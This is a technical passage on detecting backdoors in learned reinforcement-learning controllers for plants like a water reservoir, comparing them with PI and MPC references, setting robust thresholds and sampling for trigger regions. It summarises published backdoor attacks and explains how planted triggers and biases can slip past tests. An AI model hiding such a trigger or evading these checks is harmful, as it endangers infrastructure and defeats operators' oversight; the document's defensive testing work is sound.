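This is the best of the four measures for a persistent bias. A pump command that is 0.03 too low for a day leaves the tank 259 m³ short of water, which is 65 cm of depth, if the learned controller hardly reacts to changes in level near the middle of the tank. If it corrects errors as strongly as the PI formula does with a fixed *I*, the level settles only 7.5 cm too low, which a tester could easily miss.

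Controllers can also produce similar trajectories while issuing very different commands. Suppose the PI controller holds the pump at 0.5, while a backdoor alternates all day between running it at full command for 15 minutes and stopping it for 15. The two levels stay within about 11 cm of each other, but the backdoor starts the pump 48 times a day and may wear it out early. One-step distance detects this immediately because the commands are always 0.5 apart.

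This pattern was common among honest controllers in Sarhadi's tests on a simulated underwater vehicle. In a simple turn, a classical controller without the integral term, an MPC and a learned controller had similar squared heading errors of 4.75, 5.78 and 4.29, but their rudder commands moved by a total of 60, 23 and 371. In a harder test with sensor noise and limits on the rudder, a PID-type controller and an MPC had errors within 3 per cent of each other, but the PID-type controller moved its rudder command more than 900 times as much. An engineer might choose either of these classical controllers as a reference.

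### Why operators install learned controllers

A learned controller is meant to diverge somewhat from a classical one. In the simulated Brussels house of Liebeskind and colleagues, the learned controllers used about 15 per cent less energy than the PI controller but hardly less than the MPC. An operator who already has a good MPC therefore needs a reason other than energy savings to use a learned controller.

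One such reason, according to Sarhadi, is to reduce the work of redesigning and retuning controllers for each system. Agyei and colleagues add that some problems are hard to model or have objectives that are hard to specify well. Each reason suggests where to expect innocent divergences. A controller installed to save money will differ from the classical one around price changes. One trained on many versions of a pump may differ most when the real pump is worn and the PI gains no longer suit it.

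Agyei and colleagues also observe that reinforcement learning's successes have not yet led to widespread industrial adoption. The most detailed recent comparisons with classical controllers come from vehicles and simulated test problems. For a reservoir or a chiller plant, these comparisons are a better guide to the pattern of innocent divergences than to the size of those divergences.

### How far sound controllers differ

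*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) compares ten controllers on the same task, steering a simulated underwater vehicle with eight thrusters along an L-shaped pipeline about 10 m long while staying 1.2 m from it. Four of the controllers were trained with widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3), and the other six were classical. Each controller made 30 runs with rocks in random places.

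| Controller | Type | Runs completed | Tracking error | Mean squared thruster command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | learned | 100% | 0.146 m | 0.330 |
| TRPO | learned | 100% | 0.142 m | 0.230 |
| DDPG | learned | 63.3% | 0.375 m | 0.758 |
| TD3 | learned | 0% | 0.055 m | 0.138 |
| PID | classical | 100% | 0.215 m | 0.409 |
| Neuro-fuzzy copy of the PID | classical | 100% | 0.211 m | 0.405 |
| Feedback linearization | classical | 100% | 0.231 m | 0.372 |
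| Fuzzy logic | classical | 100% | 0.243 m | 0.400 |
| Sliding mode | classical | 100% | 0.293 m | 0.414 |
| MPC | classical | 80% | 0.177 m | 0.448 |

The five classical controllers that completed every run used similar amounts of thrust, from 0.372 to 0.414. Both learned controllers that completed every run used less, and they differed from each other more than any two of those five did. Chin and colleagues fitted the neuro-fuzzy controller, a small network, to the PID's commands, and its thrust came within 1 per cent of the PID's. That is roughly the agreement to expect when there is no reason for a network to differ from its reference.

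These are averages over whole runs, so they understate the divergence. Two controllers with the same average thrust could push in opposite directions at every moment. Chin and colleagues also trained each network only once, and a second PPO run might have given a different figure.

The TD3 result suggests that strange behaviour in a particular state is not enough to establish a backdoor. Under TD3, the vehicle followed the first half of the route more accurately than under any other controller, then stopped for good at the corner. Its tracking error was the lowest in the table because the calculation covered only the part of the route that it travelled. A tester who found this fault in a purchased controller might well suspect a backdoor triggered by position, like the square around the charging station in the attack by Younesi and colleagues. Chin and colleagues attribute the fault to ordinary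 training, in which the network settled on a poor strategy under its settings.

Agyei and colleagues removed one obvious source of divergence by giving both sides the same objective. Their classical controller is a linear quadratic integral (LQI) controller, which, like a PI controller, adds up past errors. An engineer computes its weights from a plant model to minimise a cost made up of squared errors and squared commands. The networks' reward was the same cost with a minus sign. TD-MPC2, the fourth algorithm, learns a model of the plant and plans with it. The largest command that each controller issued in response to a change of target was:

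| Plant | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.81 | 2.10 | 2.64 |
| Two masses and a spring | 3.14 | 2.32 | 1.18 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| Underwater vehicle, heading | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quadrotor height, simulated | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Quadrotor height, real | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The learned commands peak higher than the classical ones on the reactor and lower on the two masses, so learned controllers are not always more aggressive. The first two plants are linear, and in theory the LQI commands minimise this kind of cost for a linear plant, so a perfectly trained network would have produced nearly the same commands. Much of the gap in those two rows must therefore come from imperfect training, or from details such as how much weight the algorithm gives to later rewards. A backdoor test can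 therefore find divergences that have neither a malicious cause nor a useful purpose. Agyei and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers did not perform significantly better than a simple classical one.

The two quadrotor rows show that divergence can change between the simulator and the real machine. DDPG's largest command was a third higher than the LQI's in simulation and 60 per cent lower in flight. A tester who uses only simulated states may therefore misjudge how much divergence is normal on the real machine, and should include states from the plant's records.

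Divergence can also arise because the reference controller is at fault. Agyei and colleagues made the underwater vehicle's task harder by adding rudder limits, noise, a disturbance and behaviour missing from the model. The LQI controller suffered from windup, and its oscillations grew without bound. All four networks brought the vehicle to its target, although none had trained under those conditions. The learned controllers would have diverged hugely from the LQI controller in that test because they were controlling the vehicle correctly and it was not.

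In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argue that many published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of learning. They examined work on quadrotors that must follow a moving target, where the usual baseline is a geometric controller, a fixed formula with adjustable gains for position and orientation. Researchers had often tuned this controller by hand for hovering and given it no information about where the target would go next, while some of the networks were trained on the real task and received the upcoming path. Kunapuli and colleagues tuned both controllers automatically for the same objective, on the same paths and with the same look-ahead. In simulation, the network then scored 14.2 out of 15 and the geometric controller 13.4. On a quadrotor with a fixed arm, the geometric controller scored slightly higher, with 13.8 against 13.6.

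The remaining differences depended on the situation. The network corrected large initial errors faster, and the formula was more accurate once the system had settled. In a ball-catching task with 0.79 seconds to reach the ball, the network succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts and the formula in 30 per cent. With 1.99 seconds, the figures were 99 and 97 per cent. In a plant, divergences not caused by a backdoor may also be largest just after a disturbance, so the tester should not compare them with divergences from quiet periods.

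The network's position error also never quite reached zero, even after the quadrotor had settled. A clean policy can therefore have a small persistent bias, which would be hard to distinguish from one planted by an attacker.

A clean policy may also behave very oddly on equipment that its simulator modeled poorly. When Kunapuli and colleagues trained a network with simplified motors and tested it with realistic ones, its score fell to 2.9, while a network trained with realistic motors scored 13.1. The geometric controller scored about 12.7 with either tuning.

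*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, an older benchmark, compares classical and learned controllers on nine simulated systems that are closer to infrastructure. It tests the classical controller supplied with each system against networks trained for the purpose, and reports 100 simulations per controller with random inputs. On hard safety limits, the classical controllers did at least as well on seven of the nine systems, and clearly better on a wind turbine and an automatic parking system. The two kinds were about equal on cruise control, lane keeping, a chemical reactor and an engine's fuel control. The learned controllers did better on a steam condenser and a water tank, where the PID controllers overshot and briefly broke the limits. A tester comparing controllers on the water tank would therefore find some of the largest divergences at moments when the PID controller was making the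 mistake.

### Clean policies also differ from each other

Even agents trained with the same algorithm can perform very differently depending on which implementation of it was used. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, applied differential testing, the method McKeeman used on compilers, to five published implementations of PPO, training agents with each on 56 video games. Agents trained with three of the implementations beat human scores in half of the trials, while agents trained with the other two did so in fewer than 15 per cent. Even the three better implementations differed significantly from each other in nine games.

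Hundal and colleagues traced the gaps mainly to small differences in the code. In a pilot study of another algorithm, they found that one library filled in missing video frames with copies and another with zeros, and that the two libraries began reducing random exploration at different times. They also repeated a published study with a different implementation of the same algorithm, and two of the three results they checked were reversed.

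They compared scores rather than actions. Policies with different scores must act differently somewhere, but the scores do not show where or by how much, and policies with equal scores may differ too. A reservoir with one pump is also much simpler than a video game and probably leaves less room for variation. One clean policy is therefore a poor standard for normal behaviour, so a tester needs several, and should train them with the same software and settings as the suspect policy if the supplier will disclose them.

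### Setting a threshold

A single threshold for the whole reservoir would not work. At peak price and a medium level, a cost-saving controller may regularly run the pump 0.5 below the PI command. A threshold high enough to allow this would also allow the divergence in state B. The tester should first sort the states into operating regimes, which are ranges of conditions where similar behaviour is reasonable. For the reservoir, the tester could start by sorting states by price and level.

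Here are nine signed divergences from each of two regimes, again with fictitious numbers. Each list includes the state of interest.

| | Peak price, 2.5 to 3.5 m | Peak price, above 4.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Signed divergences | −0.70, −0.62, −0.55, −0.50, −0.48, −0.41, −0.35, −0.30, −0.20 | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.50 |
| Median | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0.13 | 0.02 |
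| State of interest | A: −0.50 | B: 0.50 |
| Robust score | −0.1 | 16 |

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances from the median, so half of the values are at least that close to it. The robust score is

$$z = \frac{\delta - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. A common rule treats scores above 3.5 or below −3.5 as outliers. By this rule, state A is ordinary for its regime, and state B is far outside the normal range for its own.

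The more familiar rule, which flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, would miss state B. Its value of 0.50 raises the mean of the list to 0.074 and the standard deviation to 0.1605, so it is only 2.65 standard deviations from the mean. In a list of nine values, no value can be more than 2.67 standard deviations from the mean. A real test would use hundreds of states per regime, which removes this limit, but a cluster of triggered states can still inflate the standard deviation enough that the rule misses them. The median and the MAD hardly change as long as the triggered states are a small minority.

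The rule fails when the MAD is zero. This can happen when the tank is nearly full, because both controllers may command exactly 0 in more than half of the states. Any nonzero difference then gets an infinite score. The tester can prevent this by setting a minimum for the denominator, such as 0.02, chosen so that smaller differences have no practical effect on the pump.

Regimes have hard boundaries, and a state just below 4.5 m is much like one just above it. A fitted model of the expected divergence avoids this. Suppose that at peak price the learned controller typically runs the pump at 30 per cent of the PI command. The expected divergence is then

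$$\hat\delta = -0.7\,u^R$$

For state A this gives −0.49, leaving only −0.01 unexplained. For state B it gives 0, leaving the whole 0.5 unexplained. The tester computes robust scores from these remainders instead of the raw divergences. A realistic model would also use the hours left until the price changes, the demand, and the time since the last disturbance. Fitting the model by minimizing total absolute error instead of squared error keeps a few extreme states from skewing the fit.

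The cut-off of 3.5 is only a starting point. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 47 of every 100,000 states that don't trigger a backdoor would exceed it. Real divergences usually include more extreme values than a bell curve would, particularly where a controller switches a pump on or off, so the tester may have hundreds of states to examine.

Clean policies offer a better way to choose the cut-off. Suppose the tester trains 19 of them and records each one's highest score over the same 100,000 states. If the suspect policy is also clean and comes from the same kind of training, its highest score has a one in 20 chance of exceeding all 19. With only four clean policies, the chance is one in five. Adding more states does not lower these chances, because all the states from one policy reflect the same training run. Chin and colleagues trained their PPO network in 9.2 minutes and their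 TD3 network in about 75, so training 19 networks would take roughly three hours for PPO or one day for TD3. Training on a detailed simulator of a large plant could take much longer.

The clean policies can also help identify unusual commands at individual states. If they all stop the pump at state B, a command of 0.5 from the suspect policy deserves attention. A command of 0.2 at state A is unremarkable if the clean policies' commands there are spread between 0 and 0.5.

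### When the calibration data come from the suspect policy

The clean policies have to come from a simulator that the operator trusts. Retraining in the suspect simulator would not help, since the attack by Rathbun and colleagues planted its backdoor in repeated training runs. If an operator without a second simulator uses the suspect policy's own divergences as the baseline for normal behaviour, that baseline can include the backdoor's effects.

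Suppose a tester collects 10,000 calibration states from the suspect policy, and 20 of them lie in the trigger region, where the backdoor stops the pump and the PI controller commands full pumping. The tester accepts one false alarm per 1,000 states, so he sets the threshold at the eleventh-largest divergence, expecting ten states to exceed it. But all 20 triggered states have a divergence of 1, the largest possible, so the threshold is also 1 and no state exceeds it. If the largest divergence among clean policies were 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 would catch all 20.

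The median and the MAD resist this kind of contamination only while triggered states are a minority in each regime. In a regime that covers all evenings and levels from 2.0 to 2.5 m, the backdoor that stops the pump between 2.0 and 2.1 m on weekday evenings is triggered in about one state in seven if the states are evenly spread. The median then moves only a little. But if the tester narrows the regime to weekday evenings between 2.0 and 2.1 m, every state is triggered, so the median divergence is −1 and each state gets a score of zero. Using fairly broad regimes, and fixing them before anyone looks at the divergences, reduces this risk.

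A fitted model can fail in the same way. A large neural network fitted to the same data can reproduce a dip in a band 10 cm wide, and it would then predict the pump stop as normal behaviour. A formula with one or two coefficients is too simple to reproduce the dip. Testing the model on days it was not fitted to gives no protection if the trigger also occurs on those days.

A persistent bias is the worst case. If the backdoor lowers every command by 0.03, every divergence and every median shifts by the same 0.03, so no score changes. The tester can detect the shift by calibrating on clean policies only if the average commands of those policies agree closely. If those averages typically vary by 0.02 between training runs, a bias of 0.03 is only 1.5 times the usual variation, and the tester has no good reason to suspect it.

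Without a trusted simulator, the tester can still calibrate on two trusted controllers. The MPC built from the reservoir's drawings and data sheets responds to the price and the PI controller does not, so the gap between their commands shows how much divergence the price alone should cause in each regime. This calculation uses no data from the suspect policy, but it also leaves out the harmless irregularities of neural networks, so it will produce more false alarms than calibrating on a set of clean policies would.

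The tester can also examine the 20 largest raw divergences in each regime, without using a threshold. In the example with 10,000 states, a backdoor that evades the threshold would fill one regime's list if all its states fell in that regime.

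## Deciding which plant states to compare

The comparison can reveal a backdoor only if at least one of the compared states lies in the backdoor's trigger region, however well the tester sets the threshold. The tester can take states from the plant's logs, from simulated rollouts, from an even spread over the operating envelope (the range of conditions the plant is built for), or from the full range of values the sensors can report. The full range includes physically impossible combinations.

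### Where the states come from

| Source | Triggers it can reach | Triggers it misses | Innocent divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant logs | ordinary readings that occurred in the logged period | rare conditions, forged readings | few |
| Rollouts under either controller | conditions that the controller brings about | conditions that neither controller brings about, forged readings | more, mostly around price changes |
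| Even spread over the envelope | any large enough region of possible conditions | very narrow regions, forged readings outside the envelope | many, because a clean network has had little training in some of these states |
| Full sensor range | forged readings and impossible combinations as well | narrow regions, which are now harder to hit | very many |

Logged states are realistic and easy to obtain, but they depend on which controller was running the plant. If the PI controller kept the reservoir between 3 and 4 m all year, the log has no states between 2.0 and 2.1 m, and comparing the controllers on every entry will not reveal a backdoor in that band. A learned controller that saves money lets the level fall during the peak and refills the reservoir at night, so a rollout under it may pass through that band on many weekday evenings. Rollouts that include a burst main or a failed pump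 will reach additional states.

Logs could easily lack the states that trigger a backdoor. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) describes a learned controller that drives one automated car to relieve congestion, with a backdoor that depends on the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. When the car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, 13.45 m behind a vehicle travelling at 3.64 m/s, the poisoned controller braked at 2.1 m/s², whereas the genuine command was 0.18 m/s², and stop-and-go waves returned. Each value is ordinary in slow traffic, but a log of free-flowing traffic would contain no such combinations. Test states spread evenly over speeds and gaps would reach them if there were enough points.

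Sources that cover a wider range of states produce more divergences that don't come from a backdoor. Suppose the level sensor in a 5 m tank can report anything from 0 to 10 m. At a reading of 8 m, the PI formula stops the pump, but a clean network trained only on levels up to 5 m could issue almost any command. The tester should therefore keep a separate list and cut-off for each source, and run the clean policies on the same states. With a single cut-off, thousands of odd commands at impossible levels would hide one odd command at a level the tank reaches every week.

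### The chance of hitting a trigger region

Suppose that the trigger region fills a fraction *p* of the space from which the tester draws states at random. Each state misses the region with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent states all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If the tester finds nothing, the same formula limits how large the region can be. The largest *p* that would still produce a complete miss 5 per cent of the time satisfies

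$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which is accurate for small *p*. After 100,000 misses, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the region fills less than 0.003 per cent of the sampled space. For 99 per cent confidence, 4.6 replaces 3. By the same formula, the tester needs about 3/*p* samples for a 95 per cent chance of a hit.

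That number grows quickly with the number of inputs in the trigger. If each of the trigger's *k* inputs must lie within a window of 5 per cent of its range, *p* is 0.05 to the power *k*. The times below use the computing speeds from the simulated Brussels house.

| Inputs in the trigger | *p* | Samples for a 95% chance | Network time | MPC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 0.03 seconds | 80 minutes |
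| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 480,000 | 11 seconds | 22 days |
| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 190 million | 70 minutes | 24 years |

A PI formula takes almost no time to compute, so a tester who uses it as the reference can run even the comparisons in the last row. An MPC is only practical for checking the states that the PI comparison has already flagged.

Besides taking computing time, random sampling produces false alarms that a person has to check. At the bell-curve rate of 47 false alarms per 100,000 states, the search for the four-input trigger should produce three triggered states among roughly 230 false alarms, which a person could work through. The search for the six-input trigger should produce three among about 90,000, so random sampling would probably hit the trigger region without anyone noticing. This is one reason to use the guided and exact searches described in the next section.

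Inputs outside the trigger do not affect these figures. A network with 27 inputs and a trigger on two of them still needs only 1,200 random samples. A full grid would be infeasible, since 20 values for each of the 27 inputs make 20²⁷ combinations.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and uniform over the space. If the tester doubles the range of each of six inputs to include forged readings, the same trigger region fills a sixty-fourth of its former share, and the tester needs 12 billion samples instead of 190 million. States taken from logs are neither independent nor uniform. A year's log has 35,040 states, but the level hardly changes from one to the next. If only one state a day counts as independent, the bound is 3/365, or 0.8 per cent, instead of 0.009 per cent. The bound also applies only to the share of time that the plant spends in the region under similar operation,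 and a region that the plant rarely visits can still fill a large part of the envelope.

The risk can be large even when *p* is small, because a region that fills 0.003 per cent of the envelope could lie where the plant passes every evening.

### Triggers outside the plant's normal states

Many backdoors in the research literature have triggers that, by definition, lie outside the states the plant can reach. A tester who samples only reachable states cannot find such a trigger with any sample size, because *p* is zero. The proof for the malicious-simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues depends on this separation between triggered and reachable states. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) also assumes it, so that the reward for obeying the trigger never conflicts with the reward for the ordinary task. The paper adds that an attack can still work in practice if the triggered states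 are merely rare in normal operation. Sampling evenly across the envelope could reach those states.

Other attack models involve only reachable states. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the attacker disturbs how the system moves from one state to the next, but can only move it to states that were already possible. Testing needs both kinds of sampling.

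A range check on each sensor does not exclude every unnatural input. Ashcraft and Karra trained an agent to play the video game Boxing from the numbers in the game's memory. Their trigger multiplied every number by ten and kept the remainder after division by 255, so each value stayed within the permitted range, but the game would not normally produce the combination. The agent's average reward was 52 without the trigger and −66 with it. They also trained an agent to navigate a maze, using a trigger that the environment produces by itself, a cross or T of lava squares. This agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 runs without the pattern and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 runs with it.

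*Angel or Demon* (2026) uses triggers that hold a single sensor reading at a fixed value. In one, a simulated lunar lander's left leg sensor reads 0, meaning no contact with the ground. This reading is normal in flight and contradicts the other readings only once they show that the craft has landed. The reservoir's equivalent would be a flow meter that reads zero while the pump reports full speed. To find such a trigger, the tester has to vary the two readings separately, which a plant simulator can't do unless it can simulate faulty sensors.

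Operators can also filter out unnatural readings before they reach the controller. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a learned controller for mobile networks. The controller's input is the last 20 steps of eight measurements, 160 numbers in all. Because the measurements are correlated, clean inputs vary mainly along a few directions in this 160-dimensional space. The filter keeps the part of each new input that lies along 20 of these directions and removes the rest. Against four attacks, it restored all of the performance lost to the trigger.

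That result follows largely from the set-up, because they had confined the triggers to the directions that the filter removes. When they instead let the trigger alter the measurements freely, the result depended on how much of the trigger lay outside the clean directions. One attack, with 98.5 per cent outside, was still harmless after filtering. For the other three, with 36 to 67 per cent outside, the filter restored at most 22.1 per cent of the lost performance. A neural network trained to reconstruct clean inputs restored at least 94 per cent for all four. But all four triggers were forged readings that looked different from clean ones. A good filter will pass a trigger unchanged if it is a genuine reading, such as a level of 2.05 m on a Tuesday evening.

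### Inputs that the reference controller does not use

The PI command depends only on the level and the demand, but the learned controller may also receive the price, the hour, a weather forecast and status flags such as "pump under maintenance". An attacker who wants a trigger that rarely occurs by accident has good reason to use these extra inputs, and the tester can check them separately.

Write *x* for the plant state and *z* for the inputs that the reference does not use. The tester holds *x* fixed and changes *z* to *z′*. The reference command stays the same, so it cancels out of the change in the signed difference:

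$$\delta(x,z') - \delta(x,z) = u^L(x,z') - u^L(x,z)$$

Any jump therefore comes from the learned controller. The test also cancels all innocent divergence that depends only on the plant state, so its results are much less confounded than those of an ordinary comparison.

The sweep also takes little computing time. To find the backdoor that stops the pump between 2.0 and 2.1 m on weekday evenings, the tester could compute the command for every hour of the week at every multiple of 10 cm from 1 to 5 m. That is 41 × 168 = 6,888 commands, which take less than a fifth of a second to compute. At 2.0 m, the command drops to zero on weekday evenings. The artificial flag from the malicious-simulator experiments would be even easier to find because it has only two values, so the tester only has to switch it on and off in a few states.

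Changing one input at a time misses a trigger that depends on two inputs at once, such as a certain price on a certain weekday. Setting all the unused inputs at random covers this case, and the table of sample sizes still applies. If the trigger needs each of two inputs to fall within a window covering 5 per cent of its range, the test needs about 1,200 random settings for each plant state.

A jump is legitimate if the input carries information about cost, demand or equipment, and the command moves in the direction that fits this information. The pump should slow down when the price rises, stop when the maintenance flag is set, and perhaps start earlier when the forecast is for a hot day. Jumps that depend on the clock are harder to judge because the time of day is related to both price and demand. A network may stop the pump at 17:00 because the peak price starts then, or start it at 05:00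 because customers draw more water from 06:00. To separate these effects, the tester can hold the price fixed and change only the time. If the command still drops on Friday evening but not on Saturday evening at the same price and level, only a difference in expected demand could justify it, and the tester can check the demand records for one.

The way pumping changes with price can also help the tester detect a backdoor. Suppose the tester raises the price from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.001. With a clean network trained on the two prices 0.08 and 0.24, pumping may drop anywhere between them, and the drop may be steep. But if the pump runs at 0.116, stops at 0.118 and runs again at 0.120, cost cannot explain the pattern, because there is no reason to pump at the higher price and not at the lower one.

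Some combinations of settings in a sweep will be contradictory, such as a peak price at 03:00. A clean network has never trained on these, so its output may jump arbitrarily. The tester should therefore sweep the consistent combinations first, and compare jumps at the contradictory ones with those of clean policies.

### Attackers who control only some inputs

The attacker's access also affects which sweeps to do first. A price feed or weather forecast usually arrives over a network from another company, while forging a level reading may require access to the sensor or its wiring.

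*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* studies this situation on a small wheeled robot that steers by a camera and a laser range scanner. The attacker can place a printed patch on the floor in view of the camera but cannot alter the scanner's 36 distance readings, which change as the robot moves. A backdoor trained with one fixed patch may fail because the network has learned the patch together with particular distance readings. The proposed attack uses an image generator to vary the patch during training, so that the network learns to respond to a family of patches under varied distance readings.

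On the real robot, this attack produced the attacker's chosen movement in 83.5 per cent of trials, compared with 21.3, 34.5 and 57.0 per cent for three earlier attacks. Without the patch, the poisoned robot reached its goal in 89.1 per cent of trials and an unpoisoned one in 91.1 per cent. With a second training algorithm, this attack succeeded in 76.3 per cent of trials and the earlier attacks in at most 46.5 per cent.

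A more reliable backdoor is easier for the tester to find. If an attacker can forge the price but not the level, a reliable backdoor has to work at almost any level. The trigger region is then narrow in the price and wide in everything else, so a fine sweep of the price at a few plant states should reveal it. If a trigger works in 83.5 per cent of plant states, testing two randomly chosen states gives at least a 95 per cent chance that one or both will show it. If it works in 21.3 per cent, the tester needs 13 states. The robot's figures are rates per trial, so this example only shows the scale. Limited access doesn't hinder an attacker whose trigger is a state that the plant reaches by itself.

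### Ranking states by how much the command matters

With a limited number of comparisons, the tester can give priority to states where a wrong command would do the most harm. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, turn this idea into an algorithm. It requires a model of the plant with a finite number of states and actions and a known probability for each transition. For every state *s* and action *a*, the algorithm computes *e*(*s*, *a*), the highest probability of staying safe that any controller could still achieve after taking *a* in *s*. The importance of the state is the largest gap between two actions:

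$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,\,a'} \big( e(s,a) - e(s,a') \big)$$

The algorithm queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, removes from the model the actions that the policy did not choose in those states, and recomputes the ranking. It also computes a pessimistic estimate, which assumes that the policy takes the worst possible action in every state not yet queried. A state that is safe even under this assumption is provably safe within the model. If the policy chooses an unsafe action in a queried state, the states that lead to it rise in the next ranking.

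Pranger and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In a small maze with lava and slippery tiles, 33 queries were enough to sort all 196 states into 145 safe and 51 unsafe ones. Choosing the queries at random took nearly 196. In the drone task, which had 25,517 states, the ranking cut the time from about 1,793 seconds to 270 at one wind setting. The drone's policies had been designed to be safe, but at the two strongest wind settings the algorithm found 15 and 775 states in which the drone behaved unsafely when a safe choice existed.

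For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, researchers grouped similar high-ranked states into clusters, tested a fifth of each cluster and applied the results to the rest, which cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. This shortcut relies on the policy acting alike in similar states, but a backdoor is designed to make it act differently in a triggered state. If one state in a cluster of 25 is triggered and the tester runs the policy from five of the 25, there is an 80 per cent chance that the triggered state is not among those five, though a run from a neighbouring state might still pass through it.

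If demand on the reservoir is a steady 0.05 m³ per second and the controller issues one command per hour, stopping the pump for an hour breaks the 1 m limit when the level is below 1.45 m, and an hour of full pumping overfills the tank when the level is above 4.55 m. These states have the highest possible rank, and the rest start at zero. If the policy chooses well in all the high-ranked states, the algorithm has proved that the level stays within its limits from any permitted start. It never queries the policy between 2.0 and 2.1 m, so it would miss the backdoor there. Under these assumptions the backdoor could not empty the tank, but it could still waste money or wear out the pump. To look for it, the tester would need the version of the ranking that Pranger and colleagues describe for performance instead of safety.

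The proof covers only the states in the model. If the model has no maintenance flag, the algorithm never tests what the policy does when someone forges that flag. A continuous pump command also has to be reduced to a short list of values, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

*Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses a related method to rank whole trajectories. For each state, it takes the gap between the agent's estimates of future reward for the best and worst actions, then weights that gap by how strongly the agent is heading for its goal. The method does not need a plant model, but it is the wrong choice for a suspect policy because the estimates come from the same training that may have introduced the backdoor.

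### Controllers with memory

Comparing controllers at a single plant state is not enough when the learned controller responds to a sequence of readings, as some do. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, which appear in one step, from sequential triggers, which extend over several. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a sequential trigger of up to ten steps. Its backdoor is in a network with an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. In *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), the backdoor activates only after a particular sequence of actions and stays hidden in standard evaluations. A reservoir controller might have a backdoor that activates only after the pump has started and stopped three times within an hour.

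The tester then has to draw histories and give each one to both controllers. Choosing the value at every step at random would be useless. If a trigger requires one input to be within a 5 per cent window at each of ten steps, uniform sampling needs about 31 trillion histories, and in nearly all of them the level would jump in ways that are physically impossible for a tank. Realistic histories have far fewer degrees of freedom. Over two hours of steady demand and pumping, the starting level and its rate of change determine the whole sequence, so a trigger with a 5 per cent window on each again takes about 1,200 samples. The tester can take more irregular histories from stretches of logs and rollouts, but needs a separate sample for forged sequences.

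The histories also have to be long enough to contain a trigger. The mobile-network controller of Uddin and colleagues takes exactly 20 steps as input, so nothing older can affect its command. An LSTM has no fixed limit, so a clean result on two-hour histories is no evidence against a trigger that takes a day to complete.

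## Searching for the largest divergence, and proving a bound on it

Random sampling chooses each state without using earlier results. A guided search uses the divergences found so far to choose the next state, and often finds large divergences after far fewer comparisons. The search can still miss a narrow trigger region. For small networks, an exact method can compute the largest divergence anywhere in a bounded set of states and prove that no state in the set exceeds it.

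### Guided searches

Mutation-based fuzzing comes from software testing. The tester keeps a pool of states, makes small random changes to some of their inputs, and runs both controllers on the results. The tester adds a changed state to the pool if the controllers diverge more on it than on the original. The method doesn't need the network's weights, and it works with any reference, including an operator rule.

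Fuzzing makes progress when small changes to a state lead to slightly larger divergences. Against a trigger with a 5 per cent window on each of six inputs, it does no better than random sampling, because a state that matches five of the windows has the same divergence as one that matches none. A search that could detect each match separately would need about 120 tries, 20 per input, instead of 64 million. Some fuzzers try to do this by also keeping any state that activates a new combination of neurons. That helps if different neurons respond to different windows, which the tester cannot know in advance.

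Bayesian optimisation suits slow comparisons, such as those with an MPC that needs four seconds per command. It fits a statistical model to the divergences measured so far, then tries a state where the model predicts a large value or is very uncertain. The usual models assume that nearby states have similar divergences. Suppose the tester has compared the controllers at levels of 1.9 and 2.2 m, and the model assumes that divergences typically vary by 0.3 over distances of about a metre. Its uncertainty at 2.05 m is then only about 0.005, so the search is unlikely to try that level, even if a backdoor stops the pump there. Assuming a shorter distance makes the search more thorough, but it then needs to test so many states that it no longer suits slow comparisons.

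Gradient ascent requires the weights. At each state the tester computes how fast the divergence changes with each input, moves the state a small step in the direction of the steepest increase, and repeats. On a weekday evening with demand at 0.05 m³ per second, the reservoir's PI controller commands full pumping up to 2.25 m and 0.4 less for each metre above that. Suppose the learned controller behaves the same way, except that its command starts to fall at 1.5 m and a backdoor stops the pump between 2.0 and 2.1 m. Apart from the backdoor, the divergence rises from 0 at 1.5 m to 0.3 at 2.25 m, stays at 0.3 up to 4 m, and then declines.

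Gradient ascent from 1.8 m moves up into the trigger region if its steps are short enough. A step of 0.2 m could skip the region by going from 1.95 to 2.15 m. An ascent from 2.2 m moves away from the region, and one from 3 m does not move at all because the divergence is flat there. Gradient ascent succeeds only from starts between 1.5 and 2.1 m, which is 15 per cent of the permitted range, compared with 2.5 per cent for random sampling. It would have had no advantage over random sampling if the attacker had put the trigger region in the flat part, at 3 m.

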